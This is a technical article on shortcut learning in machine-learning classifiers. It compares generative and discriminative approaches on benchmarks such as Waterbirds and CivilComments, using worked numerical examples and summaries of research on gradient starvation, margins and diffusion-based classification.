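# Generative classifiers, discriminative classifiers and shortcut learning: does modelling the whole input help, and can a shortcut be isolated in a latent subspace?

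## Shortcuts and the two ways to build a classifier

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a classifier, a program trained to label inputs such as photographs or comments, relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. Some networks recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. A pneumonia detector worked at a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones, because it had learned to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from and how common pneumonia was there. It identified the system partly from a metal token visible in the scan.

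Two proposed remedies for shortcut learning use generative models, which model the input itself, not only its label. One classifies with the generative model directly. The other trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. The training is meant to concentrate the shortcut in a small part of the code, and a classifier then uses the rest. Published results disagree about each remedy, sometimes on the same dataset.

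### Waterbirds

The standard example is a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The species determines the label, so gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds and sparrows as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds.

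The background is therefore a shortcut, or spurious feature. The bird's appearance is the core feature, meaning one that predicts the label both in training and after the shift. Label and background together define four groups, two majority groups in which they match and two minority groups in which they don't. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images in a set with the training set's proportions, but wrong on every minority image. To expose this failure, researchers compute accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest figure, called the worst-group accuracy. It is zero for the background-only classifier. Real networks are less extreme. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image network that reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

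Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy, so a model with higher ID accuracy tends to look more robust. Effective robustness is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds that of other models with the same ID accuracy.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task the classifier is meant to perform. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. If the same photographs were used to classify habitats, the bird would be the spurious feature. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time near water) from those that arise in collecting the data, such as a photographer's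 signature that appears only on waterbird pictures. In both cases, the training data contain only images and labels, which don't show which features the classifier was meant to use.

### Discriminative, generative and hybrid models

Write x for the input and y for the label. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given each label, and turns it into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

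$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Here p(y) is the prior, the probability of each label before seeing the input. The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier chooses the label with the largest p(x|y)p(y).

An invented collection of 4,000 bird photographs contains 1,000 waterbirds and 3,000 landbirds. As in the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of each group appear on their matching background and 5% on the other. A model extracts only the background and whether the feet look webbed. Feet look webbed in 90% of the waterbird photographs and in 10% of the landbird photographs, where bad angles and mud mislead the model. These rates are the same on both backgrounds. A new photograph shows webbed-looking feet on a land background.

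- For "waterbird", p(x|y) is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Multiplying by the prior of 0.25 gives 0.01125.
- For "landbird", p(x|y) is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Multiplying by the prior of 0.75 gives 0.07125.

Bayes' rule puts the probability of "waterbird" at 0.01125 / 0.0825, or 13.6%. The classifier answers "landbird", against the evidence of the feet.

Some models mix the two approaches. The log-probability of an input and a label together splits into two parts, log p(x,y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x), and a hybrid model trains on both, using the first to model the input and the second to predict the label. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, describe a closely related design for text, which they call a pseudo-generative model. It is a language model that trains on each text followed by its label and predicts the label as the next token. Most of its training is on the input,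 as in a generative classifier, but it still predicts the label from p(y|x). Whether training on the input is enough to change its use of shortcuts has to be tested by experiment.

The experiments use three kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an input into a list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder that reconstructs the input from that code. A latent subspace is a chosen subset of the code's dimensions, and latent splitting means training the model to put the shortcut in one subspace and the remaining information in another. A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise mixed into an image, and it generates new images by starting from pure noise and removing noise repeatedly. An autoregressive language model predicts each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and multiplying the predicted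 probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Diffusion models and language models model p(x|y) when they receive the label as an extra input. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) combines two of these kinds by running its diffusion classifiers on the latent codes of a VAE, which replace the 196,608 numbers of a colour image with 4,096.

### Why perfect models agree

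We can also solve the problem discriminatively, by counting among the same 4,000 photographs. Of the 50 waterbirds on land, 45 have webbed-looking feet, and so do 285 of the 2,850 landbirds on land. That makes 330 photographs like the new one, and 45 of them (13.6%) show waterbirds, the same result as before.

The match occurs because p(x|y)p(y) and p(y|x)p(x) both equal the joint probability p(x,y), so p(x|y) and p(y) together determine p(y|x). A perfect model of p(x|y), with the right prior, therefore makes the same prediction as a perfect model of p(y|x) on every input that can occur in training, and uses the shortcut to the same degree.

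If every bird becomes equally likely to appear over water or land, the background terms cancel, and the correct probability of "waterbird" for the same photograph becomes 0.225 / 0.3, or 75%. Both perfect models still give 13.6%, even though the generative one fully models how feet look in each class.

The more uncertain the core feature leaves the label, the more a perfect model uses the shortcut. If landbirds never appeared to have webbed feet, p(x|y) for "landbird" would be zero for any image showing them, and either model would predict "waterbird" with certainty on any background. The real Waterbirds dataset should be closer to this case than to the invented one, since the label is a function of the species and most photographs presumably show enough of the bird to settle it. A few labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical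 Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version with corrected labels. A near-perfect model of either kind would have little use for the background there. So when a network scores 60.0% on waterbirds on land backgrounds, most of its errors probably come from how it learned rather than from the distribution it was learning.

Any difference in robustness between the two kinds of classifier must therefore come from limited data, imperfect models or the path training takes.

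The effect of limited data is easy to see in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified four in ten test images in its worst group. It had fitted those few examples without learning anything general enough to classify new ones reliably.

Generative classifiers normally rely on imperfect models, because modelling every pixel of an image is much harder than choosing between two labels. A diffusion model only approximates log p(x|y), and errors in that approximation can shift predictions in either direction.

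Many settings of a large network's parameters fit the training data equally well, and the course of training determines which one the network ends up with. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual training objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Training with a generative objective may produce a different classifier, even though both objectives would ideally lead to the same one.

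The equivalence also covers only inputs that can occur in training. For a tissue slide from a hospital with a new staining method, the training distribution may not determine an answer, and each model extrapolates in its own way.

### Fifty years of comparisons

Statisticians compared the two approaches long before research on shortcuts began. Efron (1975) compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with a generative method that fits a normal (bell-shaped) distribution to each class. Logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as efficient, so it would need roughly one and a half to two times as many examples for the same precision. This result applies to data that are normally distributed, which favours the generative method because it assumes normality.

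By the end of the 1990s, the prevailing view favoured discriminative methods. Vladimir Vapnik had argued for solving the classification problem directly, without first solving the harder problem of modelling p(x|y). Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, showed that this view was only partly right. They compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent of each other once the label is known. Both draw a linear boundary. With unlimited data, logistic regression reaches the best linear boundary, so naive Bayes can at most equal it and will often do worse where its independence assumption fails.

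But naive Bayes can approach its own final error with far fewer training examples than logistic regression. With n features, logistic regression needs on the order of n examples. Naive Bayes has the easier task of estimating each feature's frequency separately, and under certain conditions (roughly, that a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the label) it needs only on the order of log n. Going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies the first requirement by a hundred and the second by two. Ng and Jordan therefore expected the generative classifier to be ahead on small training sets and the discriminative one on large ones. Experiments on 15 datasets largely showed this pattern, though on a few, mostly small ones, logistic regression never caught up.

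The result depends on its assumptions. Efron had found no such dramatic gap, and Ng and Jordan attribute part of the difference to his generative model, which estimated all the correlations between features and so could not learn quickly either. In *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, Xue and Titterington doubted that the two regimes were so distinct, and argued that the choice should depend on whether one is more confident in one's specification of p(y|x) or of p(x,y). Model size also matters for modern text models. Kasa and colleagues trained transformers, the networks behind today's language models, from scratch on nine text datasets. With a single layer, every method performed near chance on little data, and the discriminative model pulled ahead as data grew. Only the larger models reproduced the earlier pattern, with twelve-layer autoregressive and diffusion models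 ahead when there were few examples.

These comparisons are mostly about accuracy on data like the training data, so they bear on shortcuts only indirectly. A method that learns quickly from few examples might help most in a group with 56, but none of the theory shows that it will learn the core feature there.

Geirhos and colleagues made the connection to shortcuts explicit, and were more cautious about it than some later work. They wrote that discriminative learning picks any feature sufficient to separate the classes in a given dataset, whereas learning to generate the data forces a network to model every variation in it. They added that this alone need not produce useful representations, let alone OOD generalisation. They thought disentanglement might help, which is the attempt to give a generative model a latent code whose parts correspond to separate causes in the data. Classifying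 from selected parts of a latent code descends from that idea. Li and colleagues took up the stronger part of the argument, that a model that must account for all of x cannot model only the shortcut.

### The benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested their generative classifiers on five datasets widely used in this literature. Two of them, Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits of CelebA, have the four-group structure that Sagawa and colleagues set up. The other three come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring distribution shifts. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) gives the sizes of these three training sets, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) describes the labels of the two image datasets among them.

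| Benchmark | Task | Training examples | Shortcut or shift | Score reported under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 4,795 | Water or land background | Worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | 162,770, of which 1,387 are blond men | Gender | Worst-group accuracy |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour tissue in the centre of a slide image, or none | 302,436 | Staining and sample collection, which vary by hospital | Average accuracy at a hospital absent from training |
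| FMoW | Building or land use in a satellite image (62 classes) | 76,863 | Region of the world and year | Accuracy in the worst region, in years outside the training period |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic online comment | 269,038 | Demographic group that the comment mentions | Worst-group accuracy |

The five datasets differ in how well the shortcut is known. In Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the shortcut is known and labelled. In Camelyon17, the hospitals change between training and testing, and the shortcut is whatever the network happened to use at the training hospitals. FMoW combines changes of region with changes over time, and its shift seems harder to identify, since *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* found that adapting a network to unlabelled test images helped on Camelyon17 but had no effect on FMoW.

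Experiments usually compare a new method with some of the following, all of them discriminative.

- ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss. It needs no shortcut labels.
- LfF (Learning from Failure) trains a deliberately biased network and uses it to find the examples that a second network should concentrate on. It needs no shortcut labels.
- JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a network for several epochs, then trains a second one on data in which the first one's high-loss examples appear more often. It needs no shortcut labels in training.
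- DFR fine-tunes a network on data balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. It needs shortcut labels to do this; without them, Li and colleagues could only balance the classes.
- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. It needs shortcut labels for the training data, though not at test time.

The labels can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one epoch on Waterbirds, Group DRO, which uses the labels, reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy, while ERM, which doesn't, reached 6.7%. The labels don't have to be exact. On CelebA, Group DRO reached 86.7% with gender labels, compared with 37.8% for ERM, and still reached 78.9% when it used "wearing lipstick" as a proxy for gender, along with four irrelevant attributes.

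Many claims of improvement are measured against ERM, whose reported worst-group accuracy varies widely with the training setup. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% under standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% with early stopping, all using the same pretrained network. Li and colleagues train every classifier from scratch, choose settings by ID accuracy alone, and get 32.2%. Gains over these different baselines are therefore not comparable. Even a good worst-group score can drop sharply when the data within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species inside the Waterbirds minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of one otherwise strong method fell by about 34.7%.

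## Why discriminative training settles on the shortcut

Ordinary training on Waterbirds produces networks that depend on the background. According to Li and colleagues, the network uses this shortcut to fit the majority examples confidently, the loss on those examples flattens out, and little gradient remains for learning the core feature. The network then overfits the few minority examples on which the shortcut fails.

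### Where the gradient goes

Code the two labels as +1 and −1, and let f(x) be the network's score for an image, positive for "waterbird". The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with confidence. The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy:

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

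Here p is the probability the network assigns to the true label. The factor 1 − p scales each example's contribution to the gradient, so an example the network already classifies correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing.

Suppose 90 of 100 images have the matching background. The network starts with a margin of 0 on every image, then learns the background well enough to reach +4 on those 90 and −4 on the other 10.

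| Stage | Group | Margin | 1 − p per image | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 majority | 0 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Start | 10 minority | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Shortcut learned | 90 majority | +4 | 0.018 | 1.6 |
| Shortcut learned | 10 minority | −4 | 0.982 | 9.8 |

The total falls from 50 to 11.4, and the ten minority images now supply 86% of it. The remaining gradient therefore comes mostly from ten images, which the network can fit in many ways. It could learn what waterbirds look like, or it could use details peculiar to those photographs, such as a particular branch.

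Training on the minority images also reduces the network's reliance on the shortcut. If the network could use only the background, training would settle at margins of about +2.2 for majority images and −2.2 for minority images, where p for a majority image is 0.9, the background's actual reliability. The background can keep a larger influence only if something else raises the minority margins, as memorisation does.

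A network can learn the shortcut first if the shortcut is larger in scale than the core feature. If the two were equally large, the core feature would have the advantage, because all 100 images push its weight the same way, while ten of them push against the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, used inputs of 300 numbers: a shortcut of size 10 that matched the label 90% of the time, a core feature of size 1 that always matched it, and 298 numbers of pure noise. At that scale, the shortcut's effect on the score initially grows about 80 times as fast as the core feature's.

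A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples classified all of them correctly, with a final loss of around one billionth. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched and about 30% of those where it didn't. A model that depended more on the core feature than on the shortcut would have scored at least 50% on both groups.

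The noise made this possible. Suppose the model multiplies each minority example's noise vector by its label, adds up the results and uses the sum as weights. Each minority example then gets a boost from its own noise, which grows in proportion to the number of noise features. Every other example gets only a sum of unrelated products, whose typical size grows with the square root of that number. With ten minority examples and 298 noise features, the boost is about 298 and the typical interference about 55. The model can therefore correct the minority examples without spoiling its predictions on the rest, but the correction doesn't help on new images.

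### Gradient starvation

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues gave it a formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They treat a very wide network as a linear function of its parameters and split its behaviour into directions, or features, each with a strength. One feature starves another if increasing its strength lowers the trained network's response to the other. They prove that this happens in a two-class task with two weakly coupled features of unequal strength.

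A small experiment shows the effect. A network with 500 hidden units was trained to classify points in a plane, where both coordinates helped to separate the classes, and it learned a curved boundary that used both. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes by a very small margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't bring back the curved boundary.

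Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy, penalises the square of the network's output so that the network can't keep lowering the loss by growing more confident on the majority. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The version that produced these results had four extra settings, tuned separately for each class.

They also tested it on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour matches the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. This is weaker evidence about training dynamics because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so colour predicts the training label better than shape does, and even a perfect model would use it. They also chose the settings with access to the test environment.

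When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits from Colored MNIST and left only the colour, the networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. But the network trained with the penalty was less confident in it and had learned the shapes too. On this view, the harm comes from failing to learn the core feature, not from learning the shortcut. When the dominant feature still predicts the label at test time, starvation may even help, because it keeps a network from fitting weaker features that are mostly noise.

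### The preference for large margins

Another explanation is based on the classifier that training converges to. If a linear model can separate the training classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This explanation must then show why small weights should favour the shortcut.

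In the simplest case, discriminative classifiers don't rely on the shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) considered data with one core feature and one two-valued shortcut, which gives four points in a plane. The maximum-margin classifier for those points ignores the shortcut, however strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. They identified two conditions that lead a classifier to use the shortcut.

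One is geometric. On real image data, separating more examples by their core features takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample includes more hard cases. It is therefore cheaper to let the shortcut handle the majority and use the core features only for the small minority than to use the core features for everything. Write r for the weight norm needed to separate the minority alone, divided by the norm needed for all the data. With a shortcut of size 1, its weight w in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

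$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Flipping the shortcut then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. If the minority is as hard to separate as the full dataset, r is 1 and the shortcut gets no weight.

The other reason is statistical, and it applies even in the four-point case. Early in training, all examples have similar gradients, so the majority's combined gradient is larger than the minority's and the shortcut gains weight. Later gradients remove that weight slowly because they shrink as the loss falls. The shortcut's share of the score declines in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced dataset and then duplicated its majority examples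 until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. The networks became more dependent on the shortcut, even though duplicates don't change the geometry.

Puli and colleagues proved that, in their task with noise features, the maximum-margin classifier can depend more on the shortcut than on a perfect core feature, even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. They concluded that training should aim for equal margins instead of large ones, since a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin and a shortcut can't. They tested four losses that penalise margins beyond a certain size, including spectral decoupling. Without shortcut labels for training or for choosing settings, these losses reached 74.5% to 78.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ERM, and 70.3% to 76.7% on CelebA, where ERM reached 57.5%. Each figure averages only two runs.

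The two accounts therefore give different reasons why spectral decoupling works. Puli and colleagues point out that it works in their linear task even though an assumption behind the starvation proof fails there. That is a good reason to doubt that decoupling fully explains the method's success, but it doesn't show that starvation is absent from real networks.

More recent work suggests that margins aren't the whole explanation either. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters defined by the shortcut. The directions that correspond to large clusters are learned faster, and they also keep more influence after training has finished. For a network trained on squared error, with cluster centres at right angles to each other, the weight on a cluster's direction has the size

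$$|w| = \frac{\pi \lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi \lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ the distance of its centre from the origin, and σ² the average variance within clusters. With both ‖μ‖ and σ² equal to 1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one holding 5% gets 0.05. If σ² is 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. So the size of the majority matters in this model only because examples within a cluster differ from each other.

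Squared error already penalises margins that are too large, so a preference for large margins can't be the cause here. Lim and colleagues also show that the imbalance can persist under spectral decoupling. This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' proof, because the core feature in that proof doesn't vary within a class. When it does vary, no linear classifier can give every example exactly the same margin.

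### Why larger models can be worse

A larger network has more capacity to learn the core feature, but also to memorise training examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while weighting the examples so that each group counted equally in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training example exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and was at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

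A small model can't memorise the minority examples, so when they carry a large weight in the loss it has to find a feature that works for them. A large model can fit everything, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that it then favours solutions that require memorising the fewest examples. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise some fraction of every group, which may be many more examples. When they discarded majority examples until the groups were equal, the shortcut lost this advantage. A large network trained on 3.4% of CelebA reached a worst-group error of 15.1%.

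This result is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns training that gives extra weight to the minority; with ordinary ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size. The theory also assumes that the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, which is doubtful for Waterbirds. Puli and colleagues found shortcut learning in a model with fewer parameters than examples, so overparameterization can aggravate the problem but isn't necessary for it.

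Relying on the shortcut can also improve predictions on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regularised linear regression faces a trade-off between depending less on the spurious feature and achieving low test loss on such data. A developer who selects models by in-distribution (ID) performance may therefore favour models that rely on the shortcut.

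### Predictivity and availability

These accounts all need the shortcut to have some advantage besides predicting the label well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They object that "strength" in the starvation theory mixes the two.

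They generated datasets in which they could set how predictive and how available each feature was independently. They compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier, since some use of the shortcut can be optimal. When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times, networks relied on it too heavily, even though it was right 85% of the time and the core feature was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. In an image test, the features were the colours of a circle and a square, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the bird does, so this could be partly why networks use them.

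Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, and proved that linear networks have none under certain assumptions. The linear failures described above occurred under different conditions. Hermann and colleagues' synthetic inputs contained no separate noise features, so a linear model couldn't use noise to memorise the minority. Their proof also assumes very little variation within each class, and under that condition group size stops mattering in Lim and colleagues' formula. Nonlinearity seems to make shortcut learning worse, but linear models can also learn shortcuts.

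### What a classifier's hidden layer keeps

In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) looked for the shortcut inside a trained network. They gave each CelebA image labelled blond a 0.9 probability of receiving a 10×10-pixel blue square. They trained an ordinary classifier, froze it, then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct each image from the classifier's hidden layer. The classifier had not been trained to preserve the image, so the reconstructions give an idea of what it had kept for predicting the label.

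The decoder reproduced the blue square sharply but the rest of the image less faithfully. Faces were especially poor in images with the square, where they tended to look like the same generic face. The hidden layer had evidently kept the square and lost much of the information that distinguishes one person from another.

They then trained classifiers with hidden layers of 4, 32 and 128 units and made heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to the prediction. The heatmap concentrated on the square with 4 units and extended to other parts of the image with more. This is compatible with the finding that larger models can do worse on minority groups, because a heatmap shows which regions affect a prediction, not whether the network has learned something there that generalises.

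The evidence is a handful of pictures, with heatmaps for a single test image and no measure of how much information each layer held. It supports only the limited claim that when a shortcut is predictive and takes little information to encode, a network with little capacity tends to keep it at the expense of other features. The blue square is an extreme case, since one bit is enough to record whether it is there. A forest background or the staining of a tissue slide may take much more. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also notes that models sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier than the core feature. These limits matter for Chroma-VAE, which Yang and colleagues built on the experiment, because the method relies on the shortcut fitting into a small part of the latent code.

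## How a generative model is used to classify

To classify with Bayes' rule, a generative model scores the input under each candidate label y by its log-likelihood, log p(x|y). A language model can compute this exactly, but a diffusion model has to estimate it.

### Images: comparing denoising errors

For images, Li and colleagues use a method from Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, who turned existing image generators into classifiers without further training. It has four steps:

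1. Draw a random noise pattern ε and a time step t between 1 and 1,000, which sets the amount of noise.
2. Mix the noise into the image x to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows.
3. For each candidate label y, give the network the noisy image and y, and measure the squared distance between the noise it predicts and ε.
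4. Repeat with new draws, average the errors for each label, and choose the label with the lowest average.

The right label should help the network work out what lies under the noise. The average error therefore stands in for the log-likelihood, with its sign reversed:

$$\log p(x \mid y) \;\approx\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) \rVert^2\right] + C$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the label. Li and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, but their procedure is correct, since it picks the label with the lowest error.

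The formula is an approximation, because computing the exact likelihood would require integrating over every sequence of noisy images that could lead to x. Diffusion models are therefore trained on a lower bound on the likelihood, which Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues simplify further. They drop a term for the last denoising step, which is usually small, and weight all time steps equally, as in training, because other weights reduced accuracy. Using a finite number of draws adds sampling error. When the diffusion model runs on the latent codes of a VAE, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, the score applies to the code rather than the pixels.

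These approximations wouldn't affect the decision if their error were the same for every label, but nothing guarantees that. If the bound is looser for landbirds than for waterbirds, the classifier is biased towards "waterbird". Equal weights also change the scale of the score, so adding the logarithm of a class prior no longer follows Bayes' rule exactly. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues avoid this scaling problem by giving every label the same prior probability.

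Every label should be scored with the same draws, because the sampling error would otherwise be too large for a reliable comparison. Suppose three draws give errors of 120, 95 and 140 under "waterbird" and 123, 97 and 144 under "landbird". The errors vary by more than 20 from draw to draw, but the "waterbird" error is always lower, by 3, 2 and 4. If those spreads are typical, it would take about a thousand separate draws per label to measure the gap as precisely as one shared draw.

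The choice of time steps matters too. On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the best single time step was at a medium noise level, around t = 500. But with more draws, spreading them evenly over the whole range worked better than concentrating them in the middle.

### Text: putting the label first

Language models normally start each text with a fixed marker. Li and colleagues replace it with a token for the class, so that the model predicts every later token with the label in view. The log-likelihood is then a sum over the n tokens of the text:

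$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, y)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the i-th. One pass through the network gives the whole sum for one label. Unlike the diffusion score, this is the model's exact log-likelihood, though the model itself may still be wrong about the data.

The table uses invented probabilities for the three-token comment "what utter rubbish". The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so a positive number is evidence for "toxic".

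| Token | Probability under "toxic" | Probability under "non-toxic" | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.69 |
| utter | 0.05 | 0.02 | +0.92 |
| rubbish | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.18 |
| Whole comment | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | +0.41 |

If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the comment is toxic is 60%. If only one comment in ten is toxic, Bayes' rule gives (0.1 × 0.0003) / (0.1 × 0.0003 + 0.9 × 0.0002), or 14.3%. The classifier labels this comment "non-toxic" whenever fewer than 40% of comments are toxic. The prior adds the same amount to the log ratio however long the text is (−2.20 in the one-in-ten case), so it usually matters less for long comments.

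Li and colleagues include the prior in their general algorithm, but their text classifier picks the label with the lowest loss over the text, which is equivalent to using equal priors. On a dataset where toxic comments are rare, this should make the classifier predict "toxic" more often than it would with the true prior. That would lower average accuracy but raise accuracy on groups made up of toxic comments, so part of any gain in worst-group accuracy could come from the prior and have little to do with shortcuts.

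### Putting the label last

A pseudo-generative model receives the label last, so it predicts "what", "utter" and "rubbish" without information about whether the comment is toxic. A perfect model would again give 14.3%, which already includes the one-in-ten prior. The pseudo-generative model needs only one pass, however many labels there are.

When the label comes before the text, the model can learn from every word how that word depends on the label. If the label comes after the text instead, predicting the words trains the model on language in general, and only the final prediction connects the text to the label.

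Whether putting the label first or last gives better ordinary accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Kasa and colleagues found that the label-last model generally did worse than the label-first one on small training sets, with more variation between runs, and better on large ones. Li and colleagues tested how the two orders handle shortcuts on CivilComments, using identical architectures. Adding the text objective with the label last gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for plain discriminative training and 61.4% for the label-first model.

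In theory, the position of the label makes no difference to models that read a text in both directions, such as masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words from the words on either side. Kasa and colleagues list their text diffusion model as generative, but the name can mislead. The model classifies by filling in a hidden label after the text, so the decision comes from p(y|x). In a shorter workshop version of the same work, they call it pseudo-generative.

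### Why the objective might resist shortcuts

In Li and colleagues' core argument, a discriminative network has little left to learn from a photograph of a bird on water once it can predict the label from the background. A generative model receives the label as input, so it can't reduce its loss by predicting the label. After it has learned to predict the water, it still has a large loss on the bird, which it can reduce only by learning what birds look like.

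An experiment on CivilComments measured the size of the gradient for individual comments during training. The minority group was toxic comments that mention Black people. For the discriminative model, the gradient on majority examples soon vanished, while the gradient on minority examples started high and then decayed as well. For the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, and both rose slightly.

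This confirms that the signal lasts, but not that it helps the model learn anything useful about the label. Li and colleagues point out that a model can always make a single example more likely, so the example's gradient never reaches zero. That gradient could just be improving how the model predicts spelling, grammar or the texture of leaves.

Some information theory shows how little of the loss concerns the label at all. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. With two equally common labels, knowing the label can shorten the description of an input by at most one bit on average, and describing a photograph takes thousands. If the background matches the label 95% of the time, it accounts for this much of that bit:

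$$1 + 0.95 \log_2 0.95 + 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.71$$

That leaves at most 0.29 bits for the bird and everything else. A discriminative model that has learned the background also has 0.29 bits left to gain. The generative objective therefore doesn't offer a larger reward for connecting the bird with the label.

If a generative classifier has an advantage, it must lie in how easily the model connects the bird to the label. The model already has to represent the bird to predict the image, so that representation may be easy to connect to the label. But a label-last model also has to represent the whole text, and that didn't help on CivilComments. Predicting the features from the label seems to matter more than representing them.

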